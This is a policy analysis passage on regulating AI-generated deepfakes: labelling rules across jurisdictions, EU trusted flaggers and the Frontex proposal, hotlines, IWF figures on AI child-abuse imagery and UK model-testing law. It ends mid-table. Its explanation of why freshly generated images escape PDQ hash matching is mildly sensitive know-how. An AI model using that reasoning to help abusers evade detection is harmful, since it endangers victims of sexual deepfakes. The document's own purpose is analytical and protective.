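Mike Masnick objects to the whole approach in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). He argues that people have mostly recognised deepfakes for what they are, and that watermarks will expose honest users to accusations of cheating. A text watermark makes a model slightly more likely to choose certain words. It shows at most that AI was involved, and it may not distinguish someone who had AI write an essay from someone who had AI edit it. This is a good argument against treating a detector's result as proof of misconduct, but it is much less convincing for realistic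 video, where viewers want to know whether the event happened.

### One video under three sets of rules

Suppose a student uses an AI app to make a realistic video of a fire at a real railway station and posts it on a large platform as a joke. The video is a deepfake under EU law, whose definition covers places and events as well as people. Countries differ on what must happen next.

| | European Union | China | India |
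|---|---|---|---|
| Company that provides the app | Hidden marks and a means of detection | Visible label and hidden metadata | Visible label, plus permanent metadata where feasible |
| Student | No duty under the AI Act | Must declare the video as AI-generated | Must declare it when the platform asks |
| Platform | No duty under the AI Act if it only hosts | Must check the metadata and add a label | Must check the declaration and add a label |

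China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, set out three labels for platforms to use, depending on the evidence. A platform labels a video as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform merely finds traces of AI. India's *Information Technology Rules*, as amended in February 2026, require large social media services to ask uploaders whether content is synthetic and to verify the answer by technical means.

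The same unlabelled video could therefore put a platform in breach in China or India, while in the EU there might be no breach by anyone. If an advertising agency had made the video for a client, EU law would require the agency, not the platform, to label it visibly.

A global company could avoid the legal conflict by following the strictest rule everywhere. It would then label more deepfakes, and probably more genuine footage too, because a platform held responsible for every missing label has reason to label doubtful cases. The technical conflict is harder to avoid. China prescribes its own metadata format, and a platform that reads only Content Credentials would miss it, just as LinkedIn missed Meta's tags. Outside testers can count missing labels the same way in every country, but they need to know the local law before they call one a violation.

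### Why testers need the platforms' data

Posting test files requires only an account. It shows how a platform treats those files, but not how much of the AI content people encounter carries a label. Researchers need a sample of real posts to measure that share.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit organisation, took this approach with search results. About half of the posts with AI imagery that it found on TikTok were labelled. On Instagram, 3 out of 13 were labelled (23%), a sample so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 50%. Researchers also have to decide for themselves which posts are AI-generated. Most people watch what the recommendation system shows them rather than search results, and outsiders cannot easily sample those recommendations.

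Article 40 of the DSA can get researchers better data from very large services. Vetted researchers have the right to request internal data. A wider group, including researchers at non-profit organisations, can ask the company directly for data that is already publicly accessible on its service. Both groups must be studying systemic risks in the EU, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A subscription publication might struggle to meet the requirement of commercial independence, however good its tests are.

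A company can obstruct such research by restricting access to its data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, in the first decision of its kind under that law. One breach was that X's terms prohibited researchers from collecting public data automatically and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other two concerned its paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. The decision was not specific to AI-generated content, but anyone counting unlabelled deepfakes on X would have met the same obstacles.

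In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct its violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The approval does not itself give researchers access to data, and the best evidence of a change will be X promptly granting their applications.

Better access would be especially useful now that companies must make their generators' output detectable. A researcher could draw a random sample of posts, run them through the companies' detectors and count the AI-generated ones that lack a label. The count would be a minimum, since each detector generally recognises only its own company's content, and only if the marks have survived the upload. To test Grok's images on X, the researcher would need posts from X and a working detector from Grok's maker. That company is legally required to make its output detectable, but it has not signed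 the code that commits companies to giving researchers free and unlimited use of their detectors.

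## Trusted flaggers in the European Union

Labels are for content that may lawfully stay online, so an illegal deepfake should come down whether or not it carries one. Trusted flaggers are the outside organisations with an official role in reporting such material. National coordinators had accredited 90 of them in 22 member states by 6 November 2026, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). They include child-protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations, copyright holders, private anti-piracy firms and a few public bodies.

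The European Commission lists trusted flaggers by the type of illegal content they report, such as fraud or cyber violence, and not by how it was made. Figures on their work therefore do not show what share of the content is AI-generated.

### How Article 22 works

Suppose a consumer group in Vienna keeps finding fabricated videos of doctors recommending worthless medicines. To become a trusted flagger, it applies to the Austrian coordinator, because organisations must apply in the country where they are established. It names its area of expertise, perhaps scams and fraud, and supplies evidence that it meets the legal conditions. If the coordinator agrees, the status has no expiry date and is valid throughout the EU for every platform that Article 22 covers.

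The group then sends a platform a notice about one of the videos. Only notices within the group's area of expertise get priority, and the platform must decide on them "without undue delay". The law sets no deadline in hours or days, and it does not lower the standard of proof.

A trusted flagger's yearly report must cover the notices it sent, the types of illegal content involved and how the platforms responded. If many of its notices are poor, it risks suspension and then the loss of its status. Euroconsumers (2026), an association of consumer organisations, wants coordinators to treat a first problem more leniently than repeated failures, and to give flaggers enough detail and time to defend themselves.

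Trusted flagger status applies across the EU, but much of the law on illegal content is national. One country might ban any deepfake of a candidate in the week before an election while its neighbour allows it. A flagger in the first country could properly report such a video, and the platform would then have to decide whether to block it there or everywhere. The Commission's draft guidelines suggest that a careful assessment of a flagger's notice may help a platform recognise the same content as illegal in other member states. *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026), from two organisations that campaign for free expression, warns against this because whether content is illegal may depend on completely different national laws. This objection applies most to political speech and least to fraud, which is illegal everywhere.

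### Misleading content that breaks no law

Much misleading AI-generated content is lawful. A party supporter might use AI to fill the empty seats in a video of a rally, or a website might publish an AI-written article full of invented history. In most countries neither is illegal in itself, so trusted flaggers cannot use their priority channel to report such content. Some flaggers, including two Greek fact-checking organisations, have "negative effects on civic discourse and elections" among their areas of expertise, but even they can use the channel only for content that breaks the law.

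Voluntary schemes can cover more content, since a company may let partners report anything that breaks its own rules. The European Commission's *Study supporting the implementation of the trusted flaggers mechanism*, published on 29 May 2026, drew on desk research and interviews. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the study identified 47 voluntary schemes, of which platforms ran 31, civil society groups 12 and governmental organisations four. The schemes often chose their flaggers by reputation. The most common subjects were intellectual property, cyber violence (including violence against women) and the protection of minors. Some also dealt with elections and civic discourse.

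The flaggers who report lawful but deceptive AI content therefore tend to be ones the company has chosen and can remove. An organisation can hold the official status and also belong to a voluntary scheme. EFF and ARTICLE 19 want the voluntary schemes to continue, partly because groups outside the EU cannot obtain the official status.

### The draft guidelines

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026) together with the study. The guidelines would help coordinators decide whom to accredit, suspend or remove, and explain to platforms how to process notices. There were a little over 70 trusted flaggers at the time. Euroconsumers cites the draft's estimate that they send only about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive. On that estimate, flaggers can make a difference only if their notices are much better, or cover much more,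 than those from ordinary users and other organisations.

Several provisions would make flagging easier to check. Each flagger's yearly report would follow a template that lists each notice's legal basis, whether the platform disputed the notice and what action the platform took. A platform that restricts a post after a flagger's notice would mention the notice in its statement of reasons to the uploader. Neither measure would reveal how many notices concerned AI-generated content, because the template would record a fraud notice the same way whether the fraudster used a deepfake or a human actor.

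Under the draft, financial support from a platform is "not, in itself, incompatible" with independence. Euroconsumers welcomes this and wants coordinators to ask for more information about funding only when there are concrete signs of a problem. It has an interest in the outcome, since it describes partnerships with companies, including platforms, as a normal part of a consumer organisation's work. Its proposal is also somewhat circular, because coordinators are unlikely to notice signs of a problem in funding agreements they have not seen.

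The European Commission extended its consultation from 26 June to 10 July and planned to adopt the final text in the second half of 2026, according to its *Targeted consultation* (2026). The final text will not be binding. On 18 November, Jahangir still described the guidelines as a draft. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings the national coordinators together, met the next day. Its summary of the meeting mentions new election guidelines due before the end of the year, but not these guidelines.

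### What flaggers say about the work

Legal scholars disagree about what trusted flagging does. Appelman and Leerssen describe three competing accounts, which Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) summarise in *There is literally zero funding*. The first is that flagging brings expertise and excluded voices into moderation. The second is that it lets public and private bodies use each other's power without answering to anyone. The third is that it is mostly for show, because platforms appear to share control while keeping it.

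In late October 2025, Sekwenz and colleagues wrote to all 46 organisations then on the public list of trusted flaggers. Seven agreed to interviews of about an hour, with eight participants in total because two people took part from one organisation. The researchers found six themes: obstacles on the platforms, lack of staff and money, patchy coordination with regulators, platforms' incentives, the difficulty of deciding what is illegal, and public records that misrepresent flaggers' work. Seven people from five of the organisations later discussed the results in a 90-minute workshop, and none disputed any of the themes.

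Getting accredited was itself time-consuming. One consumer organisation spent more than 200 hours on it over six to seven months, equivalent to about five weeks of full-time work for one person. The status then added duties but came with no extra funding. A participant whose organisation had no budget for the task called it "just an extra task", and at the consumer organisation whoever had time did the flagging.

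Another participant described what takes up staff time. Staff look for violations, check them, save the evidence and write a report. They then have to split the report into 20, 30 or even 60 parts because of the platform's limits, record when they submitted each part, wait for a confirmation, and check later whether the content has gone. Meta accepted 20 web addresses at a time, and another platform accepted ten, through a link that expired after an hour. Before the DSA, the organisation had simply emailed platforms, and they had reacted.

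These limits matter a great deal for AI-generated content because a scammer can produce hundreds of versions of a fake video in an afternoon, while a flagger has to report them ten or twenty at a time. In response, several organisations use their own automated tools, including AI systems that scan platforms and list suspicious posts for staff to review. These tools help flaggers handle the volume, but they may miss the same content as the platform's own tools.

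One participant suspected that platforms make reporting difficult on purpose, because successful notices cost them revenue. The study cannot establish this, because the researchers did not speak to any platform or regulator, and organisations with complaints may have been more willing to reply to the invitation. Haste or indifference could also explain the badly designed forms. Whatever the reason, the forms limit how much content one flagger can report.

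Outside evidence supports the complaints about forms and delays. vzbv, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, says that platforms sometimes answered its notices late or not at all between June and December 2025. According to heise online's *The Trusted Flagger system still has issues* (2026), Facebook took seven days to react to a fake animal sanctuary selling cow-shaped shoes for €25. The shoes were advertised as handmade but cost €3 on Temu. AliExpress deleted nothing after three notices, one of them about a toy banned from sale in the EU. The federation has also complained to the German coordinator about Google. Sekwenz and colleagues keep their participants anonymous, so the federation could be one of them, and its evidence may overlap with the interviews.

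Regulators' own staff also have doubts. Democracy Reporting International's *From Policy to Practice* found low confidence in the trusted flagger system among its 12 focus group participants. The sample was small, but eight participants came from the national coordinators, the authorities that award trusted flagger status.

The public record does not help settle the matter. Platforms must send their statements of reasons to an EU database, and the researchers showed participants its figures on flaggers. One participant had sent dozens of notices but thought that fewer than ten appeared, probably because platforms file many of the removals under their own terms and conditions, as they do with 99% of moderation decisions generally. Another participant reported content as illegal under specific laws and was told that it did not violate the platform's terms. This reply did not address the notice,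 because content can comply with a platform's terms and still be illegal.

On the whole, the interviews favour the sceptical view that platforms have given up little control. But the same participants considered trusted flagger status valuable, and one organisation that reports intellectual property violations had "a very high success rate".

### Debunk.org and the 99.8% takedown rate

Debunk.org, a Lithuanian organisation that investigates disinformation and online scams, had a much better experience. It obtained trusted flagger status in March 2025 and focused on reporting Facebook advertisements for the rest of the year. Debunk.org's *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work* records 1,468 reports to Meta between April and December. Meta acted on 1,465 (99.8%) and removed 26,255 pages and about 5.9 million advertisements.

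The organisation's analysts used software to find pages in Meta's public advertising library that advertised the same fraudulent websites. They mapped the links between them and reported whole networks with archived evidence. A report covered on average 18 pages and about 4,000 advertisements. Flaggers may send only a thousandth of all notices, but a notice like this achieves far more than a user's complaint about a single post.

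Some of the advertisements were AI-generated. One campaign promoted Chicken Road, a gambling game without a valid EU licence, with deepfakes of celebrities such as the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. Debunk.org identified the fakes by looking for visual flaws, comparing them with genuine footage and using its own classification software. It sent 381 reports about illegal gambling games of this kind, and Meta removed 6,312 pages. Another campaign used thousands of pages in the names of supposed doctors to sell fraudulent treatments, and its websites showed manipulated pictures of medical professionals. Debunk.org's 367 reports on this campaign led to the removal of 5,360 pages. Debunk.org does not say how many of the advertisements in either campaign contained AI-generated material, so a removal rate for deepfakes cannot be calculated from its results.

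What does 99.8% prove? It shows that Meta almost always did what Debunk.org asked. Whether Debunk.org was right is a separate matter, and the answer depends on how carefully Meta checked. Let *q* be the share of reports that were correct, *a* the share of correct reports on which Meta acts and *b* the share of incorrect ones on which it acts anyway. The takedown rate is then

*T* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

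Suppose Meta acts on every correct report, so that *a* is 1. A takedown rate of 99.8% then implies the following.

| Share of incorrect reports Meta would act on | Share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 98% |
| 99% | 80% |

The rate is good evidence of accuracy unless Meta approves practically everything. EFF and ARTICLE 19 say there is evidence that platforms may examine priority notices less thoroughly, but a company would have to be extremely careless to produce the figures in the last row. Meta also stood to lose money by removing advertisements. Debunk.org cites a Reuters investigation of leaked documents in which Meta projected that scams and banned goods would bring in up to 10% of its 2024 revenue. Meta therefore had little reason to remove millions of paid advertisements without looking at them, although fear of liability may have given it some. The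 most likely explanation for the rate is that the reports were mostly correct.

However, they were correct mainly by Meta's standards. Debunk.org chose pages that violated Meta's Community Standards, with an emphasis on fraud, whereas trusted flagger status covers illegal content. The two categories overlap heavily for fake investments and unlicensed casinos, but agreement that the pages broke Meta's rules is weaker evidence that a court would have found every one illegal. The cases were also relatively easy, because nobody has a free-speech interest in promoting a bogus arthritis cure. An organisation that reported borderline political satire with equal care would surely get a lower rate.

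A takedown rate also leaves out the scams that the flagger missed. Debunk.org puts the total reach of the removed advertisements at 2.34 billion, counting a person once for each advertisement they saw. According to the leaked documents, Meta showed 15 billion scam advertisements a day worldwide. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is so wide that nine months of very successful flagging can have addressed only a small part of the problem.

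The rate also does not reflect how long a removal takes or whether it lasts. Meta took 75.4 hours on average to decide, and weekly averages ranged from 7.4 to 332.8 hours. In one campaign, which promised refunds to people who had already been defrauded, individual advertisements often ran for only 6 to 15 hours, so most would have ended long before an average decision. Removing them still had some use because Meta also took down 874 of the pages behind them, which made it harder to publish more. A participant in Sekwenz and colleagues' study described large pages that had come back after three removals because their owners could also use the DSA's complaint procedures.

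Other flaggers report much lower rates. e-Enfance (2026), a French child-protection association, found that nearly three in four of the items it reported on X stayed up, as did more than half on Snapchat, YouTube and Facebook. Unlike Debunk.org, which concentrates on advertising, e-Enfance deals with content including intimate material shared to humiliate someone. A low rate may mean that the platform ignored good notices or that the flagger sent bad ones. To find out which, someone independent of both would have to sample the notices and assess each reported item under the relevant law. The proposed reporting template would make sampling easier because it would list disputed notices separately.

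### Rights holders as flaggers

Rights holders can become flaggers because Article 22 requires independence only from platforms. About a third of the first 70 organisations on the Commission's list have intellectual property as an area of expertise. Some are associations of film or music companies, and others are businesses, such as Piracymeter in Lithuania, Axghouse Antipiracy in Estonia and Kopjra in Italy. The list also includes CropLife Lietuva, the Lithuanian branch of the pesticide industry's association, which reports illegal products.

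There are good reasons to accredit intellectual property flaggers. A film studio knows which copies it has licensed, and a pesticide maker can recognise a counterfeit. One interviewed flagger also called intellectual property "a little more black and white" than political content. But a firm that is paid to have copies removed has little to gain from restraint. Suppose a comedian makes an AI-generated parody of a film trailer. EU law has an exception for parody, but whether this trailer qualifies may be hard to decide. The studio's anti-piracy firm would prefer it removed, and the platform risks liability if it wrongly leaves the trailer up. The only person with a strong interest in the exception is the comedian, who does not take part until after the decision.

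eco (2026), a German association of internet companies, argues that commercial flaggers resemble charities that report abuse on behalf of victims, since both act for somebody else. It points out that none of the legal conditions excludes businesses that represent clients. BVDW (2026), which represents Germany's digital industry, likewise opposes any extra criteria for private and commercial applicants. They are right about the text of Article 22. The comparison with charities is less convincing, because a victim of a sexual deepfake has a personal interest in one picture, while an anti-piracy firm may have a financial interest in the number of removals. A ban on fees per removal would deal with that more precisely than excluding whole sectors.

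There is no good evidence yet that commercial flaggers send more wrongful notices than other flaggers. A high success rate would not show that their notices are accurate, for the same reason that Debunk.org's does not. Appeals might show which flaggers send more wrongful notices, if platforms published how often they restore posts they removed after each flagger's notices.

Payment from platforms raises the opposite worry, that a flagger will report too little. One interviewed flagger had to show its coordinator that it took no platform money or only a negligible amount. Yet Sekwenz and colleagues found that the funding sources disclosed on the seven organisations' websites included platforms, along with governments, donors and corporate members. The DSA provides no funding, so organisations must find money elsewhere, and each of these sources could influence what they choose to target. Debunk.org's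 annual report describes how it keeps its staff separate from platforms and reviews its work internally, but does not list its funders.

### Governments as flaggers and the Frontex proposal

Several public bodies are already trusted flaggers. Financial supervisors in Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal use the status to report scams, which has caused little controversy. None of the 90 flaggers is a law enforcement body or an EU agency.

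On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed to change that as part of a wider reform of Frontex, the EU's border agency. It wants to create a centre that would monitor public social media posts, notify platforms of illegal material and apply for trusted flagger status. The Commission says this is necessary because smuggling networks use social media to organise unauthorised border crossings. There is a reasonable case for the centre, since advertisements for dangerous crossings can lead to deaths and a border agency probably recognises them sooner than a moderator does.

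The proposal would also let Frontex ask national authorities to order platforms to remove content or hand over user information. Critics object most to this combination. In November, twenty-eight organisations called on the Commission to withdraw the powers, as Gullo (2026) of EFF, one of the signatories, reports in *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*. They argue in their letter, which Jahangir quotes, that platforms would "logically and inevitably" treat notices from Frontex as removal orders.

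The Commission's draft guidelines raise the same concern, and paragraph 31 recommends that national authorities with the power to order removals should not also be trusted flaggers. In an example of good practice, a coordinator turns down such an authority because platforms might not know whether it was writing as an authority or as a trusted flagger. In an example of bad practice, a platform treats notices from a department of a public authority as orders, although the department has no power to issue orders. Asha Allen of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe told Jahangir that the Frontex plan therefore goes against the guidelines.

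That is true of their purpose but less clearly of their wording. Frontex is not a national authority, and it could request orders but not issue them, so a coordinator could accredit it without contradicting the wording of paragraph 31. But a platform that received a notice from Frontex would know that Frontex might request an order if the platform refused, which is much the same confusion that the paragraph is meant to prevent. The Polish coordinator would presumably make the decision, as Frontex has its headquarters in Warsaw. The critics doubt that national authorities would remain independent enough when an EU agency asks them for something.

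The centre's scope is another problem. It would monitor content about smuggling and cross-border crime, but also what the proposal calls hybrid threats and disinformation, which is often lawful. If somebody posted an AI-generated video of an invented riot at a border fence, Frontex could observe it, but in many countries it would have no illegal content to report. Frontex would then be tempted to look for a law that the video might break, or to contact the platform informally about its terms and conditions.

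### Censorship by proxy

Van de Kerkhof, a legal scholar whose work Sekwenz and colleagues summarise, warns of "censorship-by-proxy", in which public authorities restrict speech through platforms. The Global Network Initiative (GNI, 2026), whose members include technology companies and human rights groups, makes a similar argument in its comments on the draft guidelines. The argument has four premises.

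1. A government that wants to force a platform to remove a post must use a formal order, which comes with legal safeguards.
2. A public body with flagger status can seek the same removal through a notice, which lacks those safeguards.
3. The platform will usually do as it is told, because refusing is riskier than removing the post.
4. The person who wrote the post is unlikely to find out that a public body asked for its removal, and so cannot challenge the request.

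If all four hold, a government can get rid of speech that it could not lawfully have ordered a platform to remove.

GNI overstates its first premise, that an order requires judicial oversight. The DSA also recognises orders from administrative authorities, and these do not need a judge's prior approval. An order must still state its legal basis and reasons and explain how to contest it, so the difference in safeguards is real. The second premise follows from the law as it stands.

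The European Commission responds to the third premise that flaggers only submit notices and that providers have "the sole responsibility" to decide. The draft guidelines add that priority treatment does not relieve a platform of its duty to assess each notice diligently and fairly. This describes the law correctly, but the critics are predicting how platforms will behave, and a platform can have sole responsibility for its decisions and still always decide the same way.

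How platforms respond to trusted flaggers is less clear than either side suggests. X left up most of what e-Enfance reported, and AliExpress ignored vzbv, so the status alone does not make a platform comply. But a company may respond differently to a border agency that can ask national authorities for an order than to a child-protection charity that cannot threaten it. GNI proposes that platforms publish how many notices they accept and reject, with separate figures for governmental and other flaggers. A higher acceptance rate for governments could reflect undue deference or better notices, and independent lawyers would have to reassess a sample to find out.

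GNI's proposals on the fourth premise are easier to carry out. The draft already recommends that platforms tell users when a restriction followed a flagger's notice. GNI wants platforms to also say whether the flagger belongs to a government, and governmental flaggers to explain how they stay independent of the police and other state functions. It would also make these flaggers reapply every two years, since a change of government or funding can alter a body that looked impartial when it was accredited.

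The issue is most serious with police forces, because a police unit may be investigating the person whose post it reports, even if it has no power to order removals. EDRi (2023), a network of digital rights groups, argued before the system started that police flagging turns officers into judges and diverts them from prosecuting crimes. The industry group eco, which defends commercial flaggers, also sees a risk of overreach by public bodies. The industry and its usual critics largely agree here, though companies have their own reasons to want fewer official demands.

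### Pressure on flaggers

Foreign governments can also try to influence flaggers. In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. Two of them lead HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse and has been a trusted flagger since June 2025. Another heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which counted Grok's sexualised images a month later.

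HateAid had also tested how very large platforms applied the new rules. Between April 2024 and July 2025 it sent them reports of illegal content, complaints and requests for dispute settlement, and it found "serious deficiencies" (HateAid, 2025). Such an organisation is useful to regulators because it is willing to antagonise large companies. A visa ban does not stop it from sending notices, but it makes the work harder for its leaders and may discourage others from applying.

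Trusted flaggers also commonly face unofficial pressure. heise online reports that Germany's first trusted flagger, REspect!, faced hatred, ridicule and defamation after its accreditation. Critics of the system have called flaggers an opinion police, and some of the anger comes from the mistaken belief that flaggers delete posts themselves. Tech Policy Press' *The Difficult Life of Trusted Flaggers* notes that flaggers can become targets of political attacks around elections, and that misinformation researchers in the United States have had to spend time and money on lawsuits. One flagger whom Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed feared something similar in Europe. The flagger said that if a case about DSA violations went to court, the platform would have to discredit the flagger's evidence, and described the organisation's position as "making ourselves vulnerable, working for free".

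Accreditation offers little protection against any of this. A coordinator can check that an applicant is free from political influence, as the draft guidelines recommend, but cannot pay its legal bills or lift a foreign government's travel ban. EFF and ARTICLE 19 ask for mechanisms to shield civil society flaggers from abusive campaigns, but do not describe them. One option would be a legal defence fund, particularly for small organisations, which are the most likely to give up the status when it becomes expensive. Rights holders and public bodies can usually afford lawyers. If small organisations drop out, more of the remaining flaggers will have a commercial or governmental interest in what platforms remove.

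## Hotlines and the removal of sexual deepfakes

Sexual images of children are criminal in most countries, so child-protection hotlines seldom have to persuade a platform that the material they report is illegal. A trusted flagger that reports a misleading advertisement may have to do so. The best-known hotline is the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that found images credited to Grok on the dark web in January 2026. Sexual deepfakes of adults are harder to handle because a picture does not show whether the person in it consented.

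### From report to removal

When someone reports the address of a realistic AI-generated image of child abuse to the IWF, an analyst opens the page and judges the image under British law. The law treats a "pseudo-photograph", an image that looks like a photograph, much like a real photograph, and a separate offence covers non-photographic images such as drawings. If the image is criminal, the analyst also grades its severity from category A (the worst) to category C.

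The analyst then traces the site's server. If it is in Britain, the IWF informs the police and sends the hosting company a notice to remove the image. The notice is not a court order, but a company that ignores it is knowingly hosting criminal material. If the server is abroad, the IWF usually passes the report to a partner hotline or the police in that country. Until the image is removed, the IWF can put the page's address on a list that internet providers use to block access. It also adds a digital fingerprint of the image to a shared list, which member companies use to find copies.

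Under-18s in the UK can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These reports cover images faked by any kind of editing, so some may not involve AI.

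StopNCII, a service for adults run by the British charity SWGfL, accepts both real photographs and deepfakes. Victims select the image on their own phone or computer, where the software calculates a fingerprint. Only the fingerprint leaves the device, so victims do not have to show the image to an analyst at the charity. StopNCII passes the fingerprint to participating companies, but when one of them finds a match, its own moderators still decide whether the image breaks its rules. Victims also need a copy of the image, which someone who has only heard about a deepfake may not have.

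### Why hash matching misses new images

The simplest fingerprints change completely if one pixel changes, so they find only exact copies. Perceptual fingerprints change only slightly when the picture does. PDQ, a widely used perceptual fingerprint that Meta developed, reduces a picture to 256 ones and zeros. Software compares two pictures by counting the positions where their fingerprints differ, and the usual advice is to treat 31 or fewer differences as a match.

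Two unrelated pictures would differ at about half the positions, or 128. If each position behaved like a separate coin toss, the standard deviation would be

√(256 × ½ × ½) = 8,

which puts the cut-off of 31 about twelve standard deviations below the average. Real pictures are less random than coin tosses, but accidental matches should still be rare. A compressed or slightly resized copy normally stays within the limit, while heavy cropping can push it outside.

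An image generator defeats fingerprint matching by making a new picture each time. Suppose a man makes 50 sexual fakes of a colleague and posts each on ten sites, making 500 posts. If she finds and fingerprints five of the fakes, perfect matching on all ten sites removes 50 posts, or 10%. Matching misses the other 45 fakes because their fingerprints aren't on any list.

A looser cut-off for matching would help only a little. It might catch several fakes made from the same holiday photograph, since they may share its background and pose, but it might also catch the innocent original. Platforms can use classifiers to look for new images, but a classifier only estimates what a picture shows. A match to the IWF's list means that a trained person has already judged the image.

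### What the IWF has counted

In 2025, the IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). The increase looks modest because it combines two opposite trends.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI-generated images and videos | About 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
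| Videos alone | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Still images alone | About 7,030 | 4,586 | −35% |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Confirmed reports of all child sexual abuse material | 291,730 | 312,030 | +7% |

The approximate figures for 2024 follow from the 14% growth rate. The earlier video count and the totals for all material come from The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), and the number of AI reports comes from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). If the IWF counted the same way in both years, still images fell by about a third while videos went from almost none to thousands. The AI videos were also more extreme than other videos, with 65% in category A compared with 43% of those not made with AI, according to Jacques (2026) in *IWF reports sharp rise in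 AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*.

AI-generated material still appeared in only about one in 640 of the IWF's confirmed reports in 2025. That share is a poor measure of how common the material is, because the IWF counts what the public reports and what its analysts find, and its analysts find more when they search harder. The IWF also campaigns for the EU to criminalise AI-generated abuse material in all its forms, so it has a reason to publicise alarming figures. However, it led with a rise of 14%, which is modest enough to suggest that it did not want only to alarm.

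### Authorised testing of AI models

The obvious way to prevent new images is to check, before release, whether a model can produce them. British law made this risky because an image created during a safety test could itself be illegal. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025) reports that developers therefore could not test their safeguards against child abuse material.

In November 2025, the government proposed a defence for authorised testers in amendments to its Crime and Policing Bill. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) writes that the defence would also cover tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Greenberg, in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, describes the intended testers as technology firms and child-safety charities. The main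 safeguard is that testers need authorisation, so people cannot use the defence just by claiming to be researchers after the police find illegal images. The government also promised to consult experts on preventing leaks and protecting testers' wellbeing.

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but it is unclear whether the testing defence has taken effect. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide, says that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. In late August the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked a related offence as "prospective" (not yet in force). That offence covers making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for creating child abuse images. It carries a maximum sentence of five years and has its own defences, including for people who prevent or investigate crime or assist Ofcom. A charity would therefore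 be unwise to start testing based on the November announcement.

Even once it is in force, a defence only protects testers from prosecution. It does not require developers to give testers access to unreleased models or to delay a release after a bad result. Developers with weak safeguards may be the least likely to agree to a test because they have the most to fear from it.

EU law also allows for such tests, but less uniformly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, says that its ban on generating child abuse material should not prevent legitimate testing of whether a system complies. But the exception depends on a defence in national law, so a test lawful in one member state could be a crime in another.

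### A watchdog paid by the industry

Internet providers set up the IWF in 1996, after London's police warned them that they could be prosecuted for illegal material in online newsgroups. Most of its money still comes from the fees of member companies, which include some of the largest platforms, so its analysts are paid by companies whose services they check.

Funding the IWF through member fees threatens the accuracy of routine notices less than it sounds. Members do not pay by the notice, and they want an accurate list, because a false entry makes them block a lawful page and a missing one leaves criminal images on their servers. The fees could do more harm to the IWF's public positions, since a charity that depends on platforms might prefer to talk about criminals and shared lists than about the design of its members' products. Its record is somewhat reassuring. When Meta, a member, extended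 end-to-end encryption to Messenger in 2023, the IWF's chief executive publicly accused it of putting abusers' privacy before children's safety.

The IWF's best-known mistake was instead to block too much. In December 2008, it put a Wikipedia article on its blocking list because the article showed the cover of a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions, a photograph of a naked girl. Many British users lost access to the article, and others could not edit Wikipedia at all. The IWF reversed the decision within days, citing the picture's age and wide availability. Nothing suggests that its funders wanted the block. The case shows that a private body's judgement can have wide effects when providers apply its list automatically.

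Independent trustees outnumber those from industry on the IWF's board. Ken Macdonald, a former director of public prosecutions, reviewed the IWF's human rights record in 2014 and recommended that a retired judge lead inspections of the hotline. Ordinary researchers cannot lawfully collect a sample of the images and check the analysts' decisions, so the public has to trust the inspectors. This makes outside inspection more important for the IWF than for other flaggers such as Debunk.org, whose reports on fake casinos anyone can check against the archived advertisements.

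Model testing would worsen the conflict of interest. If the IWF tested a member's unreleased system, a bad result could cost that member far more than its yearly fee. Funding the tests with public money or a mandatory levy on all developers would remove most of the pressure on the IWF.

### Fifty members of the European Parliament

Hotlines and shared lists work best with companies that cooperate, but many sexual deepfakes of adults are on sites that exist to publish them. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) studied such sites for the German think tank Agora Digital. Between 26 and 30 September 2026, they searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women.

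The researchers found 50 MEPs "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, of whom 46 were women. About one in six women in the Parliament were affected, compared with fewer than one in a hundred men. The researchers' categories show that "associated with" is a broad term. An MEP can appear in more than one row.

| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| Live manipulated sexual images | 8 |
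| A page pairing their biography or portrait with a link to a nudification tool | 22 |
| An active page under their name, raw photographs or a request in a forum | 11 |
| A search record whose content was no longer findable | 37 |
| A search record for a site that authorities had taken down | 26 |

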